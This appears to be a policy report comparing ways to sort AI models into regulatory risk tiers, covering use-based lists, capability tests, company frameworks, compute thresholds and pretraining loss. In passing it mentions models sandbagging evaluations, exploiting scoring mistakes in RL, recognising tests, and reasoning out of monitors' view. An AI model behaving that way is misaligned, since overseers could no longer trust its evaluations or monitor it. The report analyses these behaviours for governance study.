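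South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also has a "high-impact" category, which extends to private companies. It covers AI that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields such as healthcare, energy, hiring and lending. A company must check in advance whether its system is high-impact, and it can ask the science ministry to confirm. The EU offers a help desk for questions, but the provider remains responsible for the classification.

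Levy and Perl find that China's binding rules depend mainly on whether a service can influence public opinion. If it can, it needs a security assessment. Newer Chinese guidance, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of 2025, suggests grading risk by application, level of intelligence and scale of use. Scale is a useful addition because a mistake in a hiring tool used by half the country's employers could shut some people out of most jobs. The EU would put that tool in the same tier as one used by a single shop.

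### Can people apply the categories?

A tier based on use works only if companies and officials can tell which uses belong in it. In an early test in 2023, the German institute appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems used in business under the draft AI Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, but could not clearly classify the other 40%. If all the unclear systems had turned out to be high-risk, the tier would have held 58% of the sample instead of 18%.

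These figures predate the final Act and the Commission's guidelines, so they do not show how many systems would be unclear now. Some of the causes have changed, since lawmakers have rewritten the definition of a safety component and the guidelines include many worked examples. But the draft guidelines have over 140 pages on the listed uses alone, which suggests the short phrases in Annex III were not easy to apply, and a small company without a lawyer may still struggle to apply them.

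A 2021 experiment by CSET offers a better way to test such guidance. Several hundred people read descriptions of AI systems and classified them with competing frameworks. CSET measured whether people gave the same answers as one another (consistency) and whether those answers were right (accuracy). Both measures matter because people can agree on a wrong answer. For example, readers of the EU guidelines might all conclude that the tool for spotting unusual hiring decisions can leave the high-risk tier because it reviews decisions that people have already made, but they would be wrong because it profiles recruiters. The Commission could run a similar experiment before adopting the final version of its guidelines, using systems that its examples do not mention.

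### General-purpose models

Critics object that use-based tiers work poorly for general-purpose AI models because these models have no single function. The EU partly addresses this objection with separate rules for these models.

Most harm to individuals depends on how a system is used. A model that wrongly summarises a film does little damage, but the same mistake in summarising an asylum claim could send someone back to danger. Putting every product built on a capable model in the high-risk tier would burden the film summariser for no benefit, and exempting weak models would miss crude hiring tools that treat people unfairly.

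This reply is convincing for hiring, credit and public benefits, where an identifiable organisation chooses to use the system and can be made to follow rules. It is much weaker for deliberate misuse. The Act classifies a system by its provider's intended purpose, and according to the European Commission's draft, misuse is by definition outside that purpose, even when the provider could have foreseen it. The small open-weight model has high cyber scores, but its developer can truthfully describe it as a tool for text and code, and a criminal who uses it to break into a hospital's computers will not declare that use beforehand.

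The new ban on sexual images handles misuse differently, because a provider can break it without intending the harmful use. It covers systems that providers intend for making such images, and systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lack adequate safeguards. The safeguards must account for foreseeable attempts to get around them. Developing the technical ability to make images remains legal, and using a poorly protected system for lawful purposes does not break the ban.

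Lawmakers could write a similar rule for cyberattacks, but it would be harder to apply. Officials can usually recognise a banned image, whereas code that exploits a software flaw can be used either to attack a system or to help fix the flaw. A safeguard that blocked all such code would also hinder repairs.

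## Sorting by measured capability

A tier based on capability, unlike a list of uses, could cover the small open-weight model in the table of example systems because of its cyber scores, whatever its developer says the model is for. But someone has to decide which abilities matter, how to test for them and what score is too high.

### From a feared harm to a score

Developers usually start with a threat scenario, which describes how someone could use a model to cause severe harm. An example could be a biological attack by people with only basic scientific training. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum (an association of leading AI companies), explains how developers turn such scenarios into tests.

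The next step is to identify the obstacles that stop such people today, which experts call bottlenecks. If the main bottleneck is practical laboratory skill, regulators should test whether a model can coach a beginner through a difficult procedure, because that ability may add a lot of danger, while the ability to recite facts about biology adds little.

Written questions are quick and cheap, but they mostly measure a model's knowledge. In a more convincing test, beginners attempt a harmless procedure that requires the same skills as a dangerous one. The testers let only half of them use the model, then compare the two groups' success rates.

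Somebody must then decide what result puts a model in the higher tier. Suppose a regulator sets the cut-off at an increase of 20 percentage points in the success rate. In a trial with 100 beginners in each group, 10 succeed without the model and 25 succeed with it. The increase of 15 points is below the cut-off, but with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 25 points, so the true effect could be above or below 20. With 500 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from 10.4 to 19.6 points and the model would stay in the lower tier, but few testers could recruit 1,000 beginners for every new model.

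Developers therefore save such trials for models that cheaper tests cannot clear. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks (standardised tests) than a model that experts already consider safe, the developer may skip the trial. This shortcut is less reliable when the new model can do something the old one could not. For example, a model that can use a new kind of input to guide laboratory work may need a full trial even if its general scores are unremarkable.

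### When the result is unclear

OpenAI faced an unclear result in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the company's highest cyber level, "Critical". One is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The other is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

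Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, did well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level. Before it had a firm answer, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of it as an agent.

This approach puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to show that a model is safe. A legal tier could do the same, as the select agent rules do when a laboratory cannot tell which variant of monkeypox virus it has. The threshold would still need more precise wording before a regulator could enforce it. OpenAI does not specify in its definition how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a "hardened" target must be, so two honest testers could disagree about both.

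### How the companies' tiers differ

Company frameworks matter to regulators because laws increasingly build on them. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all do so, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from GovAI, an AI governance research centre. But the companies do not track the same dangers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, has four thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas, with a High and a Critical level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels", and its tests have alert thresholds below those levels to give the company time to prepare. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks companies to define their own tiers.

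| Framework | Areas covered | How the tiers work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known types of chemical and biological weapons; new types of these weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Each threshold has a company plan and a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biology and chemistry; cyber; AI self-improvement | High requires safeguards before release; Critical also requires them during development |
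| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research; reasoning that could undermine human control | Reaching a critical level calls for security and deployment measures |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Each provider defines measurable tiers based mainly on capability, including at least one its model has not reached |

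A model that was dangerous only because of its hacking skill would cross a threshold at OpenAI or Google DeepMind but not at Anthropic, whose policy has no cyber threshold. Yet reported hacking ability led to the June 2026 licence letter about two Anthropic models.

The same level can also bring different duties in different areas. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the 2025 version, notes that High capability in biology requires both security controls against theft and safeguards against misuse, while High capability in AI self-improvement requires only the security controls. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and that Critical capability could open new ones.

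Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed scores. In its first policy, from 2023, it matched each capability level to required safeguards and promised to pause development if it could not provide them in time. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful companies paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

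Anthropic also says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it wants developers to make a strong argument for safety, ideally to an outside body that decides whether it is good enough. This lets the evidence change as tests improve. A regulator who copied this approach would need expert judges, because a company may be too lenient about what counts as a strong argument.

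Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on the speed of AI progress. A model crosses it if the model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, better algorithms and more computing power normally produce a ninefold gain in a year. Doubling the rate would mean two years' progress in one, or a gain of about 81-fold. This kind of trigger is close to the harm that worries the company, but nobody can test a single model for it before release.

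The Code of Practice requires at least one tier beyond a model's present ability, so a company must define the next tier before its model reaches it. But each provider writes its own definitions, so one company's second tier may not match another's. A regulator could make the tiers comparable by setting common definitions and leaving companies to choose the tests, or by running the same tests on every model.

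### What the Oxford meeting agreed and left open

In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss a common standard for risk tiers. The memo by Caputo and colleagues treats tiers based on capability alone as the last resort. Where the data allow it, they prefer tiers based on the chance and size of the harm. For example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance might not. Where the error in such estimates is too large, they would use scenarios, with the full scenario as the top tier and partial versions of it as lower ones.

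Companies mostly rely on capability tests because these are easier to run than estimates of harm. Caputo and colleagues think cyberattacks are the best place to start with estimates. Organisations already report many cyberattacks, while loss of control has no similar record. Attackers will also probably use AI on poorly defended systems before well-defended ones, so small incidents should give some warning of large ones.

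The memo recommends classifying a system several times. Developers can forecast a model's abilities from its planned data and computing power, and protect the weights from theft as soon as training starts. They should then test the model during training, after each later stage, and after release if circumstances change. A new method of bypassing safeguards could move an old model up a tier even if the model hasn't changed. To keep this manageable, developers might test one representative of a group of similar older models.

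The participants debated whether to count a model's benefits. Leaving benefits out ignores what people lose when a useful model isn't released. But nobody has a good way to compare, say, economic growth with the expected deaths from a terrorist attack, so the memo recommends focusing on harm for now.

It also leaves open who should choose the safeguards. Under a "risk budget", a company could pick any combination that reduced the risk to an acceptable level, which would reward cheaper and better safeguards. Alternatively, a regulator could require particular measures in each tier, whatever they cost. That seems safer while few people can measure how well a safeguard works, and the memo suggests that protection against theft may be worth requiring in any case. The participants agreed that the current division of work between companies, governments and outside evaluators is probably not the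 best one, but did not settle on a replacement.

### A secret test for hacking ability

The US government now has a capability tier with a classified test. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to develop a benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA conducts electronic spying and protects government networks. Its director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are "covered frontier models".

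Taking part is voluntary. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that developers can ask whether a model under development qualifies, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing, but Ropes & Gray expects that the voluntary arrangement could still become a standard that companies feel obliged to meet.

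The White House completed the framework at the start of August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It showed the document to selected technology companies but did not publish it. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

Keeping some of this secret stops developers from training a model to pass the test, and it may keep foreign governments from learning which systems the United States considers vulnerable or how much the NSA knows about attacking them.

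Outsiders cannot predict or check the result. Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets the threshold, and that the public has no chance to comment on the criteria. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reported in September that more than 25 organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework. The organisations argued that secrecy favours the large companies that have seen it.

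The arguments for secrecy apply mainly to the test questions. The government could keep those classified and publish a description of the abilities that worry it, much as OpenAI does for its Critical level. Developers would then have a rough idea of which tier their systems would fall into. Publishing the exact cut-off would be riskier, since companies might aim just below it.

The Federation instead proposes that government-funded research centres with security clearance, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. These centres do not depend on developers for money, and they could catch errors without revealing the test. However, the extra step would take time, and a company outside the process would be no better able to predict its result.

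The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributes this to three unnamed people familiar with the policy. If they are right, the small open-weight model in the table would escape review despite its high cyber scores. The exemption has some logic, because the best open models are still weaker than the best closed ones and a voluntary American scheme has little influence over Chinese developers. But review before release is most valuable when the developer cannot recall the model afterwards, as is the case with open weights. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) also reports that researchers are increasingly worried about cheaper models.

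### One score for general ability

Regulators could instead use a single score for a model's overall ability. One benchmark is not enough, because the best models soon answer nearly every question correctly, and developers often test their models on different benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that

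score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%.

GPT-5 on its high setting has an estimated capability of 2.65, and the older GPT-4o has 1.77. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts scores of 79% for GPT-5 and 39% for GPT-4o. With a slope of 6, it predicts 98% and 20%. A steep slope means the tasks are similar in difficulty, so a model tends to pass most of them or fail most of them.

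A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. Many sets of values fit equally well, because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A capability of 2.65 is therefore meaningful only relative to other models and tests. A regulator who wrote such a number into law would also have to specify the version of the index.

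The research group Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated index that uses the same method with larger numbers. The group's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with a range from 151.54 to 158.38. If a tier began at 155, the model's score would fall below the threshold, but the range would extend well above it.

A capability index has an advantage over pretraining loss because it measures results. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, so it does not reflect the effects of that training (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of two models with similar losses but capability scores of 127 and 149.

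### Why a general score can miss a special danger

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number captures everything a model can do. When they compared actual scores with their formula's predictions, some Claude models did better than expected on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. Several Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. They consider this weak evidence that companies optimise for different skills.

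For a regulator, these differences may matter more than the average. A developer could train a modest model intensively on software flaws, and its weak results in history and medicine would keep its general score low. The protein design model in the table might have no score, because it proposes proteins and cannot answer general knowledge questions.

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, took the specialised approach in their 2025 Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. They assessed how much each of 57 leading tools could contribute to misuse and put 13 in the group of greatest concern, eight of which were fully open. An index like this can identify a protein design tool that a general index would miss, but experts must first decide which biological tasks are dangerous and then examine each tool. It also cannot rank a biology tool against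 a hacking tool, so a regulator would need a separate scale for every serious danger.

### How testing conditions change the score

A model's score depends partly on how much computing power the testers let it use. Models process text in small pieces called tokens, and testers usually limit how many an agent may use on each task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested agents with higher limits. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents solved about 8% of the tasks in its set of narrow cyber tests only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and that some tasks took up to 50 million.

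AISI also measured time horizons. A model has an 80% time horizon of two hours if it has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. On the cyber tests, the most advanced models had a horizon of roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. If a tier began at eight hours, these models would reach it only with the larger token budget.

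Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a small token budget cuts off the hardest ones first. In one simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget than older ones. For models released over the past year, the estimated rate of progress was about 60% higher at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A regulator that always used the small budget would therefore underestimate both the models' current ability and how quickly it was growing.

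AISI recommends reporting a curve of scores at several computing budgets. If scores are still rising when the test ends, the last score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. The curve also gives some warning of future risks, because an attack that is too expensive to run today may become affordable as computing prices fall. On a healthcare benchmark, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suspects that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work.

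Another problem with using time horizons as a trigger is that the same proportional increase can represent different gains in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 26 AI systems and 228 software tasks, defining a system's horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. A rule that added a tier for every tenfold increase would treat these two steps as equal.

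### Showing that an ability is absent

A successful test shows that a model can do something, but a failed one has several possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have used poor instructions, weak tools or too small a budget. The model may also have refused to answer, or deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

Even a company that wants accurate results can make such mistakes. In a 2024 review of its own tests, Anthropic (2026) found that some had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Its policy also called for a safety buffer large enough for a sixfold increase in scale, but the company could not confidently predict how much more a larger model could do. Anthropic thought the risk from both problems was low.

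Measuring capability is becoming harder as models improve. Companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that its risk is below some upper limit, and the essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that few tests are still difficult enough to show this. If a model passes every test of a dangerous skill, the tests can no longer show how far its ability goes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the automated research threshold then in force, but admitted that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It also published a report on the model's sabotage risk as a precaution.

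For some dangers, researchers do not yet know which abilities to test. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) took this view of loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. They suggest looking at where a system works, what tools it has and what it may do without asking. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI already partly does this by covering systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A regulator can check whether an agent has permission to change a power grid's settings without first working out whether it could cause a blackout.

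## Using training compute as a stand-in for risk

Training compute is simpler to use than capability tests, which need a trained model, skilled testers and judgement about unclear results. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and for several years it was a good predictor of how capable the finished model would be. Lawmakers in the EU and the United States therefore made it the main trigger for their rules on general-purpose models.

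*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends using training compute as a stand-in for risk. Its main evidence is scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error, or loss, falls as developers use more compute. If loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is training compute, then using ten times as much compute lowers loss by about 11%, whatever the starting point. Models with lower loss also tended to do better on a wide range of tasks. Training compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, so the newest and largest models were usually the most capable.

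Compute has practical advantages too. It is expensive, so a high cut-off leaves out universities and small firms. Companies that rent out chips can check a developer's figure without seeing how the model works. If training methods stay the same, a developer that uses less compute to stay below the cut-off will generally get a weaker model, so avoiding the tier also reduces the danger.

### Estimating the number of operations

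A common estimate for a language model is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and N then counts only that part.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24, operations. That is below both the EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25, and the usual American threshold, 10^26. Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is nearly four times the EU threshold but 38% of the American one.

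Officials can check a training compute figure against the developer's chips. Heim and Koessler calculate that one NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip, can perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. About 5,300 of these chips running at full speed would take ten weeks to perform 10^25 operations. In practice it would take longer, because chips seldom run at full speed.

In 2024 no standard way to count operations existed, but Heim and Koessler thought the details mattered little while compute was growing so fast. When compute grows fourfold a year, a 20% error in the count equals less than two months of growth. But an error that size could still put a model near a threshold in the wrong tier.

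### What the lines do in law

| Operations | Rule | Effect of exceeding the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | European Commission guidelines, 2025 | Indicates a general-purpose model, if it can also generate language, or make images or video from text |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | The law presumes systemic risk |
| 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | US Executive Order 14110, 2023 (revoked) | The developer had to report to the government |
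| 10^26, for other models | US Executive Order 14110, 2023 (revoked) | The developer had to report its training plans, its security for model weights and its safety test results |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The model counts as a frontier model, though the heaviest duties also depend on the developer's revenue |

The 10^23 figure is only an indicator in non-binding guidelines. The 10^25 presumption is part of the Act itself, but a provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk.

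The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold. Its criteria include benchmark results and the number of users. The small open-weight model in the table of example systems took 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so the Act doesn't presume that it poses systemic risk. The Commission could consider the model's high cyber scores, but officials would have to know about them first. California's law gives regulators no equivalent power, so a model that took 9.9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model there, however capable it is.

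The 2023 US order set its threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than its general one. A specialised model can be useful for designing proteins with far less training compute than general-purpose models need. The protein design model in the table would have fallen under the order if its developer had used more than 10^23 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but separate thresholds are still a sensible way to use compute as a stand-in for risk across very different kinds of model.

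### What the count handles badly

When lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining, the first stage of training, took 90% to 99% of total compute. In a 2025 article, Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind explained why total training compute had since become a poorer guide to capability.

Training compute is an imperfect stand-in for risk partly because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable with little extra compute. Developers use this method to teach models to reason through long problems, by having them attempt problems and rewarding their successes. OpenAI's o1 probably began as its older model GPT-4o, with reasoning training that took less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of difficult science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Some of the gain came from letting o1 compute for longer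 while answering. Epoch AI estimates that spending the reasoning-training compute on more pretraining instead would have achieved almost nothing.

A simple total gives every operation equal weight. If the developer of the frontier model in the table added 10% more compute for reasoning training, the total would rise from 8 × 10^25 to 8.8 × 10^25. The model might become much more capable but would stay below the American threshold. A regulator could give operations in reasoning training more weight, but nobody knows the right weight, which may depend on how capable the model was after pretraining.

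Heim and Koessler recommended counting pretraining compute alone, because later stages usually added only about 1% more and because many companies might fine-tune the same model, which would make repeated counting impractical. That advice is now outdated. Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. If both trends continued, a reasoning stage that began at a tenth of the pretraining compute would match pretraining in about five months.

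Training compute can also understate the abilities of a distilled model. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", so it benefits from the computation that went into the teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Regulators usually count only the student's training. If a company uses 5 × 10^25 operations to train a teacher that it never releases and 5 × 10^24 to train the student that it sells, the student falls below the EU line. Counting all of the teacher's compute toward every student's total would fix this, but it would also put many small, weak models in the higher tier.

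The rules also differ on synthetic data, which is training material that other models produce. The AI Act's introductory text counts the compute used to generate it, whereas the 2023 US order did not. If pretraining takes 9 × 10^24 operations and generating the data takes another 2 × 10^24, the European total is 1.1 × 10^25, which exceeds the Act's threshold, though pretraining alone would not. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, synthetic data accounted for about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget.

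Even the European approach leaves some contributions unclear. Developers use models to select and improve training data, and to build practice environments with tasks and marking schemes. They also train separate reward models to judge another model's answers during reinforcement learning. The quality of these judgements affects what the final model learns, but current rules do not count the compute behind them.

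Training compute also leaves out the tools and computation that users add after release. A Claude model has the same training compute whether a customer uses it as a simple chatbot or through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

### Frontier models below 10^26

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Many took far fewer, and some of the models below 10^26 advanced the frontier. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outsiders had assumed much higher figures. The totals include reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong forum discussion *backslashN's Shortform*.

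A model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model under California's or New York's law, even if it is among the best in the world. Anthropic could still be a frontier developer if it has trained at least one model above that threshold. The word "most" allows for this, and a commenter in the same discussion thinks the company's biggest models may well exceed the threshold. But duties that apply to each frontier model would not cover the company's models below it.

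Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute, and Anthropic expects this to continue. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run. Compute would still matter a great deal, because companies also need it for experiments and for generating data. A company's total compute may therefore be a better measure of its research strength than its largest training run. This is also part of the case for basing tiers on company spending.

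The disclosure also shows that outsiders struggle to count the models above each line. The LessWrong commenter had guessed that one recent series of Claude models took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, three times the American line. After Anthropic's statement, he considered a quarter of that figure, which would put the series below the line. A public count based on such guesses could put many models on the wrong side.

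We have no reliable current count of models above either threshold, but forecasts suggest that the EU tier will come to include many. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to handle many models or raise their thresholds over time. It expected its figures to be too low for thresholds far behind the frontier, because developers publish less about smaller models. Overestimates of the compute used for well-known models would raise the figures.

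### Pretraining loss as an alternative

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposes measuring what pretraining achieves instead of how much computation it uses. Pachocki argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that developers use other methods mainly to make that intelligence useful.

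To measure pretraining loss, testers give the model text it did not see in training. They record the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average −ln(p) over the text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. In this example it is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

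Loss reflects better data and algorithms as well as more compute, so regulators could use it to identify a powerful model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Unlike an ordinary benchmark, it does not stop being useful once models answer nearly every question correctly.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He expects important new abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test, which uses the company's own code, but he does not know which ones.

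OpenAI's models are already close to that range. Its best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November 2026 has a loss of 0.732. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before. At that rate, the loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months.

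Before 2026, however, loss barely reflected some of the largest gains in AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is useful for research and early warning, but he sees three problems with using it as a limit. He published Anthropic's figures and compared both companies' losses with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index.

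| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Kaplan's first objection is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, as the scores of GPT-4o and o3 and of the three Claude models show. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates a rough minimum for a model's capability but no maximum.

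His second objection is that companies could make a model's pretraining loss look worse with little downside. A developer could change the last part of pretraining or add another training goal, then recover the lost performance through reinforcement learning. It would lose no business, because customers don't pay for low pretraining loss. To lower the model's score on a capability index, the developer would have to sell a worse product or deliberately misreport the results.

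Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning. That could be less safe, because intense training can teach a model to exploit scoring mistakes in its tasks. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic ran automated tests for misaligned behaviour on four recent models. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may have improved its behaviour.

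OpenAI has the opposite worry about pretraining. Many safety monitors read the reasoning models write before answering, and OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan accepts this finding but expects better pretraining to improve the monitors too. Neither company has shown which danger is greater, so it's unclear whether a limit on pretraining alone would make AI safer.

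Losses from different companies are also hard to compare. The OpenAI and Claude losses in the table come from different test material. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that even on the same text, the result depends on how a model divides words into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 180, but one divides it into 200 tokens and the other into 300. Their losses per token are 0.9 and 0.6. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would appear closer to a shared limit.

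A regulator could reduce this problem by testing every model on the same secret text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters, but loss would still not reflect reinforcement learning. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements of the finished model, including its general capability and its ability to evade monitors. He would also track how much AI is speeding up AI research.

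### Whether compute still works as a first filter

Heim and Koessler proposed using training compute as a first filter to identify which models regulators should examine. They did not claim that it could measure risk accurately. A developer whose model exceeded a compute threshold would have to notify officials and study the model's risks. Better evidence, such as capability tests, would then determine which safeguards the model needed. They accepted temporary precautions based on compute, provided that the developer could drop any that proved unnecessary.

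In 2024, the AI researcher Sara Hooker questioned whether compute was a good proxy for risk at all and warned that thresholds could soon become obsolete. If she is right, a compute threshold can lead officials to spend their time on large models that may be harmless and overlook dangerous smaller ones. Heim and Koessler replied that her criticism paid too little attention to the limited purpose of a threshold. They expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually.

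Later evidence supports much of Hooker's warning. Within a few months, reasoning training produced large gains with little extra compute, and by 2026 some frontier models were below the American compute threshold. Developers could now build a stronger model with less compute by changing their methods, which weakens the claim that staying below the threshold also reduces the danger.

Still, compute can work as a first filter even if it ranks some models incorrectly. Officials can exempt a harmless model after closer study, at some cost to them and the developer. Missing a dangerous model is worse because it may never be tested further. The compute threshold therefore needs to be fairly low, and regulators need another way to include models below it, such as the European Commission's power to designate them. The EU has both, while California and New York rely on a threshold of 10^26 operations,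 which is now too high to catch every frontier model.

Anthropic has argued since June 2026 that the US compute threshold for large developers should be 10^25 operations. That would cover the frontier model in the table and probably many of the models that the current threshold misses, but not the small open-weight model, which took less than a third as much compute to train.

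## Setting cut-offs and combining criteria

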